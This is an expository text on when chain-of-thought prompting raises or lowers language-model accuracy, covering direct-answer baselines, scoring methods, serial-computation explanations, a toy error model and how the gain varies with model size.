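Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much such unrequested reasoning changes the CoT gain. They first examined 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing prevented the model from reasoning in its direct answer. They then ran 29 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, of up to 35 billion parameters. Each model answered every question in three conditions:

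- With chain of thought, the prompt included "Let's think step by step".
- In the requested baseline, the prompt asked for only the final answer, without any working.
- In the forced baseline, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens.

The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 (a set of competition problems) and 25 of the 27 BIG-Bench Hard datasets. One model did not meet the entry rules for BIG-Bench Hard, which left 28 models on that benchmark. Small changes in a prompt's wording or layout can change a score, so the researchers drew 24 prompt templates at random and averaged each model's gain over them.

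They counted a requested answer as long if it exceeded 16 tokens, the limit in the forced baseline, and called a model's share of long answers *w*. On average, *w* was 43 percent on each of the two mathematics benchmarks and 32 percent on BIG-Bench Hard. It varied widely among models, from 0 to 100 percent on GSM8K.

Because a long answer does not always contain reasoning, the researchers used a language model to check a sample of 2,525 requested answers for it. The language model detected a reasoning step in 44 percent of the long answers on BIG-Bench Hard and in at most 1 percent of the short ones. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question. By these figures, about 14 percent of all requested answers on BIG-Bench Hard contained reasoning. The shares were higher in mathematics, where the language model detected a step in about two-thirds of the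 long answers.

These answers were also more accurate than forced answers. On MATH-500, long requested answers were correct 38.0 percent of the time, compared with 17.7 percent for forced answers and 46.9 percent for CoT on the same questions.

Some models reason without being asked far more often than others, so the choice of baseline affects which models appear to benefit from CoT. Suppose CoT adds 12 points to model A's forced score and 20 points to model B's. If A never reasons in its requested answers and B does so 60 percent of the time, the gains over the requested baseline might be 12 and 8 points, so A would seem to benefit more. Switching baselines reversed the order of 18 percent of all model pairs on BIG-Bench Hard, 20 percent on GSM8K and 21 percent on MATH-500. Changing only the prompt template reversed between 4 and 8 percent.

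The wording of the prompt also affected how often the models wrote long answers. On GSM8K, every model wrote long answers to almost every question when the prompt gave no instruction about showing working. When the prompt forbade showing any working under any circumstances, the models still wrote long answers a third of the time. Forced accuracy stayed between 22.8 and 25.1 percent across all six wordings.

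Whether exemplars helped depended on the baseline. Ariel and colleagues put five example questions, with answers but no reasoning, before each GSM8K question. Average accuracy fell by 5.67 points in the requested baseline but rose by 2.87 points in the forced one. The exemplars led the models to answer briefly, which cut *w* from 43.7 to 4.0 percent. In the requested baseline, the models therefore lost the benefit of their unrequested reasoning, which the forced baseline had already prevented.

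### Marking and baseline together

On BIG-Bench Hard, the choice of marking method affected the results of Ariel and colleagues more than the choice of baseline did. Their strict scoring accepted an answer only in the required format, with the final answer in a box, while their content scoring also accepted correct answers in other formats. Human raters checked a sample of the GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard answers that only content scoring had accepted, and judged 98.1 percent of them correct. Each figure in the table is a median over the 28 models, so the gains are not exact differences between the accuracies.

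| | Strict scoring | Content scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Requested accuracy (%) | 30.5 | 58.8 |
| Forced accuracy (%) | 40.8 | 56.0 |
| CoT accuracy (%) | 51.9 | 78.6 |
| Gain over requested baseline (points) | 11.8 | 20.5 |
| Gain over forced baseline (points) | 11.2 | 23.7 |

Accepting other formats roughly doubled the median gain from CoT, because many correct CoT answers were not in the required format. Under these looser rules, the program failed to extract an answer from only 3.3 percent of CoT replies and 2.2 percent of requested direct answers.

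The marking also explains an apparently large benefit of exemplars. Five answer-only exemplars raised requested accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard by 21.72 points under strict scoring, but by only 1.42 points under content scoring. The share of replies in the required format rose from 56 to 99 percent, so the exemplars mostly taught the models where to put the answer.

### Does the gain rise with model size?

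Earlier researchers had reported that larger models gain more from CoT. Ariel and colleagues tested this under strict scoring on eight series of models, each from one developer and one generation. The table shows the number of series in which the gain from CoT increased with model size.

| Benchmark | Requested baseline | Forced baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| MATH-500 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
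| BIG-Bench Hard | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The forced baseline weakened the claim on MATH-500 and strengthened it on BIG-Bench Hard. With either baseline, CoT lowered the accuracy of the smallest model in at most three of the eight series on any benchmark. The smallest models in the study had about 2 billion parameters, far more than Flan-T5-Small.

When the researchers compared models by accuracy instead of size, more accurate models gained more on BIG-Bench Hard over both baselines. Each extra point of baseline accuracy came with 0.82 points of additional gain over the forced baseline but only 0.33 over the requested one, so the advantage of strong models looks smaller with the requested baseline.

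### Correcting for unrequested reasoning

Ariel and colleagues also propose a simple way to estimate one gain from the other. Let C be a model's accuracy with CoT and F its accuracy with forced answers. Assume that long requested answers are as accurate as CoT answers and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Requested accuracy is then a weighted average:

**requested accuracy = w × C + (1 − w) × F**

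Subtracting this from C gives the expected gain over the requested baseline:

**corrected gain = (1 − w) × (C − F)**

They tried this on Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode off. On MATH-500 the model gave long answers to 79 percent of the questions even though the prompt asked for the answer alone. Its gain over the forced baseline was 16.0 points, so the corrected gain is (1 − 0.79) × 16.0, or about 3.4 points. The measured gain over the requested baseline was 2.7 points. The model was already reasoning in most of its "direct" answers, so this small gain doesn't show that it hardly needs written reasoning.

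Across the 29 models, the correction worked well on MATH-500. The forced gains ordered 84 of the 406 pairs of models differently from the requested gains, and the correction reduced that number to 24. On GSM8K, it reduced the number from 83 to 48.

On BIG-Bench Hard, the correction reduced the number of misordered pairs only with content scoring, from 85 to 47 out of 378. With strict scoring, the number rose slightly, from 68 to 70. Strict scoring marked many short requested answers wrong because they had no box, and this formatting problem, unrelated to reasoning, lowered requested accuracy.

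The correction also failed on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The answers are often long names, so a long reply is a poor sign of reasoning, and CoT had improved accuracy only slightly.

### What a forced answer measures

Forcing the answer removes written reasoning, but it can also lower the model's accuracy. When Lei and colleagues forced answers from four models by starting the reply for them, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 59.9 percent, compared with 77.7 percent when the reasoning mode was only turned off. A plain instruction not to reason removed most of the visible reasoning and left accuracy at about 72.7 percent. With forced answers, some models left the answer box empty or unclosed, or gave a wrong answer and corrected it later, but only the first answer counted. Forcing had the opposite effect on one model in the study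 by Ariel and colleagues. Its content score on MATH-500 was 50.7 percent with forced answers and 36.2 percent when it was asked for the answer alone, even though it rarely reasoned when asked that way.

Ariel and colleagues conclude that the right baseline depends on the purpose. Someone who plans to ask a model for short answers should measure the gain against such requests. The forced baseline comes closer to comparing written reasoning with none. For a tester who doesn't yet know how the model will be used, they suggest splitting a trial between the two baselines. Anyone who publishes a gain should describe how they obtained the direct answers and how many of them were long.

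### Two errors that shrink the gain

Recent models often write reasoning in the direct run, while Flan-T5 often wrote none in the CoT run. Both errors make the two runs more alike, which brings the measured gain closer to zero. If CoT would add 10 points but half of the CoT replies contain no reasoning and score like direct answers, the measured gain is 5 points. It is also 5 points if instead half of the direct replies contain reasoning and score like CoT answers. On these assumptions, a true gain is measured as a loss only if the model reasons more often in the direct run than in the CoT run.

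Flan-T5 is very unlikely to write steps unasked, since it often writes none even when asked. Zhou and colleagues also used answer-only exemplars in their direct prompts, and such exemplars nearly eliminated long answers in the newer models on GSM8K. Parse failures probably account for most of Flan-T5-Small's accuracy loss on MMLU. But the 11-billion-parameter model also lost accuracy when Kim and colleagues ranked the options, so the text it wrote before answering must have led it to worse choices.

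## Why written steps can raise or lower accuracy

Writing out steps before answering helps most when a question needs a series of dependent operations, because a model can perform only a limited number of these before it writes its first token. It lowers accuracy when the steps contain mistakes or lead the model away from a correct answer it would have given directly. Flan-T5's average loss of about four points is the net result of both effects.

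### How writing extends a computation

The models in these comparisons are transformers, networks that process text through a fixed series of layers. At every token, a transformer has a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers, which each layer updates using the output of the layer below. A layer can run many operations in parallel, but an operation that needs the result of another must run in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent operations the model can perform in one pass.

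A model may well be able to work through the two swaps in the puzzle about Ana, Ben and Cy in one forward pass, but it might not manage twenty. If it writes "After the first swap Ben has the cup", the next pass receives that text at the first layer and can use all its layers for the second swap. This also applies to the decoder in Flan-T5.

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested this account after starting from a theorem that Chen, Peng and Wu published in 2024. The theorem concerns chains of lookups in which each result determines the next lookup. A decoder-only transformer with L layers cannot solve every chain of L lookups if

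**H × d × b ≤ n^(2^(−4L))**

Here H is the number of attention heads in a layer (units that gather information from other tokens), d is the size of each head, b is the number of bits per stored number, and n is the length of the prompt in tokens. For Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, the left side is 57,344. The condition would then hold only if the prompt's token count had more than 10³⁴ digits, but benchmark prompts have hundreds or thousands of tokens. The theorem therefore does not apply at any real prompt length, and Kurtulush uses it as motivation rather than as a prediction. It also does not cover encoder-decoder models such as Flan-T5.

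### Gains on short and long calculations

Kurtulush ran three instruction-tuned, decoder-only models on five benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH, MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HumanEval (short Python programs). Each model answered 800 questions per benchmark, except on HumanEval, where it answered all 164. In the direct runs, the prompt asked for only the answer and the token limit was 32 (64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval). In the CoT runs, the limit was 2,048 tokens. The table gives the CoT gains in percentage points.

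| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +68.0 | +59.9 | +53.9 |
| MATH | +67.5 | +58.6 | +55.4 |
| MMLU | +4.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.0 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| HumanEval | −28.7 | +9.1 | +23.2 |

The gains were very large in mathematics and close to zero on questions that mostly require knowledge. Kurtulush then grouped the mathematics problems by their number of steps, counting calculations in the GSM8K solutions and equations in the MATH ones. These are the accuracies of Qwen 2.5 32B, in percent:

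| Steps | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, CoT | MATH, direct | MATH, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2 | 97.9 | 45.5 | 88.3 |
| 2–3 | 53.8 | 94.8 | 31.0 | 88.4 |
| 4–6 | 18.0 | 91.5 | 21.7 | 85.1 |
| 7 or more | 7.1 | 92.9 | 15.4 | 82.7 |

Direct accuracy fell steeply as the number of steps grew, while CoT accuracy hardly changed. This would be expected if a single pass has too few layers for all the dependent operations. But CoT also raised accuracy by 44 points on GSM8K problems with only one calculation, which a shortage of layers can hardly explain in a 64-layer model. The GSM8K group with the most steps also has only 14 problems.

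Memorised answers do not seem to be the cause of these gains. Kurtulush repeated the GSM8K test on a version with new names and numbers, and the three models still gained between 59.8 and 65.4 points.

The account predicts harm less well. Before the main analysis, Kurtulush registered the hypothesis that CoT would lower accuracy on MMLU, reasoning that extra text adds noise to questions a model can already answer in one pass. An early draft reported large losses on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but these came from an error in the marking program, which took the first standalone capital letter from A to D as the answer. When a model discussed the options in order, the program recorded A whatever the model concluded. With correct marking, the losses disappeared and the hypothesis failed.

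The one clear loss, a 28.7-point drop for Qwen 2.5 7B on HumanEval, remains unexplained. A program takes many tokens to write even without reasoning, so this comparison is between writing the code immediately and explaining it first.

Based on these results, writing unnecessary steps does not necessarily lower a capable model's accuracy on MMLU. Flan-T5's drop in accuracy must therefore have some further cause, such as the quality of the steps it writes.

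### Is it the steps or just the extra tokens?

Kurtulush's CoT runs differed from the direct runs in two ways at once, since the models could write down intermediate results and could also use far more computation. Wei and colleagues had tried to separate these in 2022 with LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. They changed what came with the answer in each exemplar:

- In the equation-only version, the exemplar gave just the equation before the answer.
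- In the dots-only version, it gave a row of dots as long as that equation.
- In another version, the full chain of thought came after the answer, where it could no longer affect it.

The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K, on the easier word problems of ASDiv, and on a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after several people have each flipped it or left it alone.

| Exemplars | GSM8K | ASDiv | Coin flips |
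|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6.5 | 40.1 | 49.0 |
| Chain of thought | 14.3 | 46.6 | 99.6 |
| Equation only | 5.4 | 45.9 | not applicable |
| Dots only | 6.4 | 39.4 | 50.7 |
| Reasoning after the answer | 6.1 | 38.6 | 50.2 |

Dots gave the model extra passes but no benefit. In the account of serial computation, they failed because a dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it cannot carry information from the last layer back to the first as a written result does. LaMDA had presumably also never learned to use dots, so the test does not show that extra tokens are useless to every model.

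Putting the reasoning after the answer did not help, so the benefit does not come only from exemplars reminding the model of relevant knowledge. Writing only an equation worked nearly as well as full reasoning on ASDiv, where most problems take one or two steps, but did not help on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues concluded that GSM8K problems are too hard to turn into an equation in one step. In one of their examples, a player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25 percent more in the next 20. With equations only, LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. With a chain of thought, it worked out the second score first and got the correct total, 9.

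### Planning and execution

Solving a word problem involves deciding what to calculate and then calculating it. Sprague and colleagues tested the two parts separately by having models write a plan as a Python program. The models then either gave the answer at once, worked through the program step by step, or passed it to a Python interpreter. GSM8K-Hard consists of GSM8K problems with larger numbers. The figures are accuracies in percent.

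| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K-Hard | Mistral 7B, GSM8K | Mistral 7B, GSM8K-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 20.1 | 4.4 | 12.5 | 2.9 |
| Plan, then direct answer | 19.6 | 5.5 | 10.6 | 3.0 |
| Plan, then CoT | 78.7 | 32.4 | 45.0 | 18.7 |
| CoT without a separate plan | 86.4 | 32.4 | 56.2 | 20.3 |
| Plan, then Python | 80.3 | 57.9 | 59.8 | 44.2 |

A plan by itself barely changed either model's accuracy, even though it put many tokens of relevant text before the answer. The Python results show that the plans were usually good. The models could not carry out all the calculations in the moment before answering, and writing the intermediate results solved most of that problem on GSM8K. With larger numbers, the models made many more mistakes in their written arithmetic, and using the interpreter was far more accurate.

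Results on logic problems were more mixed. On the easier deduction problems in the ContextHub dataset, CoT raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 23.0 to 73.0 percent. A plan followed by a direct answer reached 55.8 percent, so planning accounted for much of the gain. On the same problems, CoT lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy from 59.2 to 46.2 percent.

### How wrong steps lower the score

Once a model has written a wrong step, it uses that step as input for everything it writes afterward. When Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions to GSM8K problems, they judged 46 percent of them almost correct, with a small slip such as an arithmetic error or a missing step. The other 54 percent showed a misunderstanding of the problem or were incoherent. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM made similar mistakes. When asked how many 6-inch pieces could be cut from a 4-foot wire, it multiplied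 4 by 6 and answered 24 instead of 8.

UL2, the base model of Flan-UL2, often wrote the right equation for a word problem and then miscalculated. On MAWPS, a collection of mostly simple word problems, it scored 16.6 percent with direct answers and 19.1 percent with CoT. When Wei and colleagues had a program redo the arithmetic in its equations, the CoT score rose to 42.7 percent.

A toy model shows how such errors add up. It is an illustration, not a finding from any study. Suppose a question takes k steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If all the steps are right, so is the answer. If any step is wrong, the chain breaks and the model is right only with probability g, as if it were guessing. Then

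**CoT accuracy = p^k + (1 − p^k) × g**

With four steps, four answer options (so g = 0.25) and a direct accuracy of 45 percent, CoT breaks even when p⁴ + (1 − p⁴) × 0.25 = 0.45, which gives p⁴ ≈ 0.267 and p ≈ 0.72.

- At p = 0.6, all four steps are right only 13 percent of the time. CoT accuracy is 34.7 percent, a loss of 10.3 points.
- At p = 0.9, all four are right 65.6 percent of the time. CoT accuracy is 74.2 percent, a gain of 29.2 points.

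So a model that gets most steps right can still lose accuracy by writing them down. The break-even value of p rises with the length of the chain, to about 0.85 for eight steps if direct accuracy stays the same. It also rises with direct accuracy, and with four steps and a direct accuracy of 75 percent, p would have to exceed 0.90. Instruction tuning that mainly improves direct answers can therefore turn a CoT gain into a loss without making the written steps any worse.

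If every MMLU question took four steps, the scores of the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 would correspond to a per-step accuracy p of about 0.74, and 0.78 would have been enough to match direct answering. A fairly small shortfall in per-step accuracy could therefore produce a loss of this size. These values are not estimates of the model's real error rate, because many MMLU questions don't need four steps.

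The formula does not account for differences in difficulty between steps, or for the fact that one mistake can make the next more likely. It also omits the possibility that a model may correct an error or fail to give a readable answer. Direct-answer accuracy normally falls as the number of steps grows, which favours CoT on long problems.

The most important simplification is the assumption that a model guesses after a broken chain. If it instead always gave the answer it would have given directly, CoT could never lower its score. CoT can lower accuracy only if the written text replaces some correct direct answers with wrong ones.

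### Voting over several chains

Self-consistency can reduce the effect of random errors in a chain. The tester samples several chains for the same question and takes the most common final answer. This works when correct chains agree and wrong chains lead to different wrong answers.

In the toy model with p = 0.6, about 35 percent of chains end in the correct option and about 22 percent in each of the three wrong ones. A single chain does worse than a direct answer, but a vote over enough chains would nearly always pick the correct option. Real models benefit much less from voting because they tend to repeat the same mistake on a question, and voting cannot remove an error that most chains share.

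In a brief experiment by Flan-UL2's developers, self-consistency raised the model's CoT score from 53.9 to 57.1 percent, while direct answers scored 55.4 percent. The benchmark was probably MMLU, judging by the model's other scores. CoT went from 1.5 points below direct answering to 1.7 points above it with no change to the model, so at least some of the original loss came from errors that varied from one chain to the next.

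The improvement requires extra computation, since ten chains take about ten times as much as one, and even one chain takes far more than a single letter. Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of computation, for example by combining direct answers to several different prompts. The Flan-UL2 figures compare a vote with one direct answer, so they show that written reasoning can be more accurate than direct answering at this size, but not that it is the better use of computation.

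### Tasks on which large models lose too

Unreliable steps do not seem to explain all the losses, because on one kind of task, writing out steps often lowers accuracy even in models that are good at reasoning. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on nine datasets in which the model has to work out a rule from examples and apply it to a new case. The rule might change a grid of symbols, turn one list of numbers into another or translate English into an artificial language. The examples in the prompt showed inputs and outputs but no reasoning.

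Direct answers scored 5.1 points higher than CoT on average, a relative gain of 20.4 percent, which implies scores of about 30 and 25 percent. Smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B tended to lose more with CoT, while the largest sometimes did about equally well with both methods. On the two datasets where the researchers could vary the number of examples, the gap widened as they added more.

Zheng and colleagues first tested whether a chain of thought lowers accuracy just by adding distance between the examples and the answer. They had models recite Shakespeare sonnets or count down from a number before answering, which produced text as long as a rationale but with no relevant content. Accuracy generally fell as the text grew longer. When they instead placed the model's real reasoning before the examples, accuracy was higher than with ordinary CoT but still below direct answering.

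Distance therefore explains part of the loss, but not all of it. On two datasets, the models did better after irrelevant text than after their own reasoning, even when the irrelevant text was longer. Distance may matter less in Flan-T5, whose decoder can draw on the encoded question as it generates each token.

On two datasets, the models were worse at stating the rule than at applying it once the researchers supplied it. But they sometimes answered correctly even after stating a wrong rule. On MiniSCAN, a small artificial language, the models both stated and applied the rule correctly in only 5.3 percent of cases, but their CoT accuracy was 16.7 percent. For many of the other correct answers, the model would also have been right if it had answered directly.

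In these models, a wrong rule thus led to some wrong answers, as in the toy model, but other answers were right despite it, as if the chain had no effect. Writing out the steps seems to add little when a rule is easy to apply by analogy but hard to put into words, whatever the size of the model. Longer reasoning did not change this much in 2025, when three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, wrote about 40 times as many tokens as models answering directly but at best matched them.

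### Correct answers from a changed hidden state

An experiment from November 2026 raises a different question, namely whether a model has to write a full chain to get the benefit of one. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 tasks, 23 of them from BIG-Bench Hard. They proceeded in four steps for each question:

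1. They had the model write a chain of thought and saved its hidden state at every token.
2. They ran the direct prompt again and again, each time replacing its last hidden state with one of the saved states. If the model then answered correctly, they labelled the saved state "recovering", and otherwise "failed".
3. They averaged the recovering states and subtracted half the average of the failed ones. The result is a direction in the space of possible hidden states.
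4. They ran the direct prompt once more, rotated its last hidden state to point in that direction, and let the model write its reply.

This single rotation raised average accuracy from 46 to 85 percent for Llama and from 52 to 86 percent for Qwen, compared with 69 and 77 percent for chain-of-thought prompting. With the rotation, the models wrote an average of 19 tokens per question, about a tenth of the length of their chains of thought. Rotating towards the average of the failed states lowered accuracy to 9 percent for Llama and 16 percent for Qwen.

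The figures are not comparable with ordinary test scores, because Mehrafarin and Konstas built each rotation from the labelled states of the question it was used on, and the labels depended on the correct answer. No model has that information in a normal test. A Llama chain supplied 185 saved states on average, of which 17 percent were recovering. The experiment also needed the full chain before it could shorten anything.

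Two further tests show that the improvement depended on this. When the researchers replaced each question's direction with the average over all questions in the task, accuracy was 46 percent for Llama and 50 percent for Qwen, no better than with the unmodified direct prompt. They also trained a program to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, which didn't improve accuracy either.

The result still suggests that a model can have useful information even when its chain ends in a wrong answer. Among the questions that Llama missed with both prompts, the rotation produced the correct answer to 64 percent, using states from a chain that had ended in a wrong answer. Some of these correct answers may come more from the answer key than from the model, particularly on questions with only two options.

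The replies also fit the serial computation account. After the rotation, Llama wrote about 3 tokens per question on Boolean expressions, compared with 39 on GSM8K and 55 on multi-step arithmetic, where it still wrote out intermediate calculations even with a hidden state chosen to lead to the right answer.

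## Model size: scores from 80 million to 540 billion parameters

The size at which chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting starts to raise accuracy depends on how a model was trained. In 2022, Wei and colleagues concluded that CoT helps only models with about 100 billion parameters or more, which would explain why it lowers accuracy across the Flan-T5 family, whose models are all far smaller. But newer models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gain more than 20 points from CoT on BIG-Bench Hard.

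### The threshold of 100 billion parameters

Wei and colleagues noticed that their smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought and scored lower than when they answered directly. The table shows the effect on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The GPT-3 models in the table were probably instruction-tuned.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Direct (%) | CoT (%) | CoT gain (points) |
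|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| LaMDA | 8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |

Even these results don't show a threshold at 100 billion parameters, because PaLM gained 20.3 points at 62 billion, while LaMDA gained only 7.8 at more than twice that size. PaLM also wasn't tested at any size between 8 and 62 billion, so its gain on these problems could have appeared anywhere in that range.

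The small models lost little accuracy on GSM8K because their scores were already close to zero. They lost much more on AQuA, a set of five-option algebra questions, where the smallest LaMDA (420 million parameters) fell from 23.5 to 8.3 percent, well below the 20 percent expected from guessing. Wei and colleagues observed that small models often repeated themselves or never reached a final answer, so parse failures probably account for much of that fall, as they do for Flan-T5-Small on MMLU.

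Small models also failed when the exemplars contained the whole method. One task was to join the last letters of two names, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". With CoT, PaLM answered correctly about 18 percent of the time at 8 billion parameters and about 85 percent at 62 billion.

To see what changes with size, the researchers read 45 wrong solutions by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. In 20 of them the model had misunderstood the problem, in 18 it had left out a step, and the other seven had faults such as repetition or invented facts. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM corrected a substantial share of each kind of error. The researchers warned that larger models usually also receive more training computation, so comparing sizes does not isolate the effect of size.

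UL2, with 20 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, was an early exception to the threshold. Tay and colleagues report that CoT raised its average from 13.5 to 15.3 percent on five arithmetic datasets and from 37.8 to 48.1 percent on six commonsense and science datasets. Accuracy rose most on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 32.2 to 61.6 percent. Most of those questions have four options, so the direct answers were only a little better than guesses, and part of the gain may come from how badly the untuned model answered directly. On StrategyQA, CoT lowered accuracy by 5.7 points from 59.0 percent. Tay and colleagues suggest that UL2's mixture of gap-filling tasks in pretraining made CoT work at this size, but they did not test this.

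### Eight sizes with the same tuning data

Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM allow a cleaner comparison because both were tuned on the same Flan mixture. The table gives the few-shot scores that Zhou and colleagues list for every size, and CoT gains calculated from those scores. The Flan-UL2 row comes from Tay and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | MMLU direct | MMLU CoT | Gain | BBH direct | BBH CoT | Gain |
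|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 80 million | 28.7 | 12.1 | −16.6 | 29.1 | 19.2 | −9.9 |
| Flan-T5 | 250 million | 35.6 | 33.3 | −2.3 | 30.3 | 26.8 | −3.5 |
| Flan-T5 | 780 million | 44.7 | 38.9 | −5.8 | 34.7 | 28.5 | −6.2 |
| Flan-T5 | 3 billion | 50.3 | 46.1 | −4.2 | 40.2 | 35.9 | −4.3 |
| Flan-T5 | 11 billion | 52.6 | 47.9 | −4.7 | 45.6 | 41.6 | −4.0 |
| Flan-PaLM | 8 billion | 49.3 | 41.3 | −8.0 | 36.4 | 31.1 | −5.3 |
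| Flan-UL2 | 20 billion | 55.7 | 52.2 | −3.5 | 45.9 | 42.7 | −3.2 |
| Flan-PaLM | 62 billion | 59.6 | 56.9 | −2.7 | 47.5 | 44.9 | −2.6 |
| Flan-PaLM | 540 billion | 73.5 | 70.9 | −2.6 | 57.9 | 66.3 | +8.4 |

Only one of the 18 gains in the table is positive. It occurs on BIG-Bench Hard, where the gain is negative at 62 billion parameters and positive at 540 billion. The gain on MMLU is negative at every model size.

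Flan-T5's loss from using CoT prompting instead of direct answering was smallest at 250 million parameters, larger at 780 million, and about four to five points at 3 and 11 billion, so it did not shrink steadily with size. From 250 million to 11 billion parameters, the direct score on BIG-Bench Hard rose by 15.3 points and the CoT score by 14.8, leaving the gap nearly unchanged.

The small loss at 250 million parameters is partly a floor effect. That model's direct score on MMLU was only 10.6 points above chance, and CoT removed 22 percent of this margin. CoT removed 29 percent of the margin at 780 million parameters and 17 percent at both 3 and 11 billion. For Flan-PaLM, the share fell from 33 percent at 8 billion parameters to 8 percent at 62 billion and 5 percent at 540 billion. Larger models therefore generally lost a smaller share of their margin above chance, although the loss in points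 hardly shows this trend.

Between 62 and 540 billion parameters, Flan-PaLM's CoT score on BIG-Bench Hard rose by 21.4 points and overtook its direct score, which rose by 10.4. On MMLU the two scores rose almost equally, by 14.0 points with CoT and 13.9 with direct answering.

The toy model of a four-step chain can produce a late jump like this. Raising the accuracy of each step from 60 to 70 percent adds about 11 points to the share of fully correct chains, while raising it from 80 to 90 percent adds about 25. MMLU offers less room for this effect because many of its questions depend on a single fact.

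If Flan-PaLM's gain on BIG-Bench Hard rose linearly with the logarithm of its size, it would cross zero at about 103 billion parameters. This estimate is close to the figure from Wei and colleagues, but it comes from only two models, one almost nine times the size of the other, and the gain could cross zero anywhere between those sizes.

Flan-UL2 continues the slow improvement, but it still scores lower with CoT than with direct answering. On questions reserved for development, Tay and colleagues found that CoT lowered its scores by 3.5 points on MMLU and 3.2 on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 6.5 and 3.9 in their own run of the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5. The two models also differ in pretraining, so size alone may not explain the smaller losses. For this comparison, the researchers used the version of each model with the best average over all four scores. They chose the publicly released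 version of Flan-UL2 by its direct scores alone, because CoT did worse.

### Total parameters and computation per token

The comparison also depends on what counts as size. Zhou and colleagues were mainly interested in mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts. Each token passes through only one or two experts in each of these layers, so the model can have far more parameters than an ordinary model that does the same amount of computation per token.

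Flan-Switch has 395 billion parameters but needs the same computation per token as the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5. After tuning on the Flan mixture, it scored 5.5 points lower with CoT than with direct answering on MMLU, and 4.4 points lower on BIG-Bench Hard. These drops were slightly larger than Flan-T5's, even though Flan-Switch has about 36 times as many parameters, but the two models also had different pretraining data.

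Flan-ST has 259 billion parameters and uses a little over twice Flan-T5's computation per token. CoT lowered its scores similarly, by 2.4 points on MMLU and 7.0 on BIG-Bench Hard. Its direct score on BIG-Bench Hard was 54.4 percent, well above the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM's 47.5 percent, so CoT again caused a larger drop in a model that was good at answering directly. Both mixture-of-experts models have well over 100 billion parameters in total, and CoT lowered their scores on both benchmarks.

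### Gains in later small models

A threshold based on computation per token does not hold for newer models either. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 23 BIG-Bench Hard subtasks before changing any hidden states. CoT raised the average score by about 21 points for Llama and 24 for Qwen compared with direct answering. The direct replies were about one token long, so they contained no written reasoning. Both average gains stay above 20 points if all versions of logical deduction count as one task and all versions of tracking shuffled objects count as another.

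Llama's direct accuracy on these subtasks was about 46 percent, almost the same as the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5's 45.6 percent. With CoT, Llama scored about 68 percent and Flan-T5 scored 41.6 percent. The prompts and the exact set of tasks differ, so a few points mean little, but a 26-point gap is too large to dismiss. Two models of similar size can have similar direct accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard but very different accuracy with CoT.

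In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) studied the model size at which written reasoning starts to help, using Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes. They had a teacher model, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, answer every training question twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. At each size, they trained one model on the answers with reasoning and another on the answers without. Three large language models then graded the test answers by majority vote, looking only at the final answer.

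The table shows how many points higher the reasoning model scored on multiple-choice questions. The general questions include part of MMLU, and the maths questions include questions from MMLU's mathematics subjects.

| Training data | Test questions | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | General | −6.1 | −0.2 | +3.6 | +5.2 | +8.1 |
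| General | Maths | +1.3 | +14.8 | +10.6 | +21.8 | +14.7 |
| Maths | General | −14.9 | −8.1 | −0.5 | +6.6 | +8.7 |
| Maths | Maths | −8.2 | +2.2 | +7.0 | +8.4 | +7.6 |

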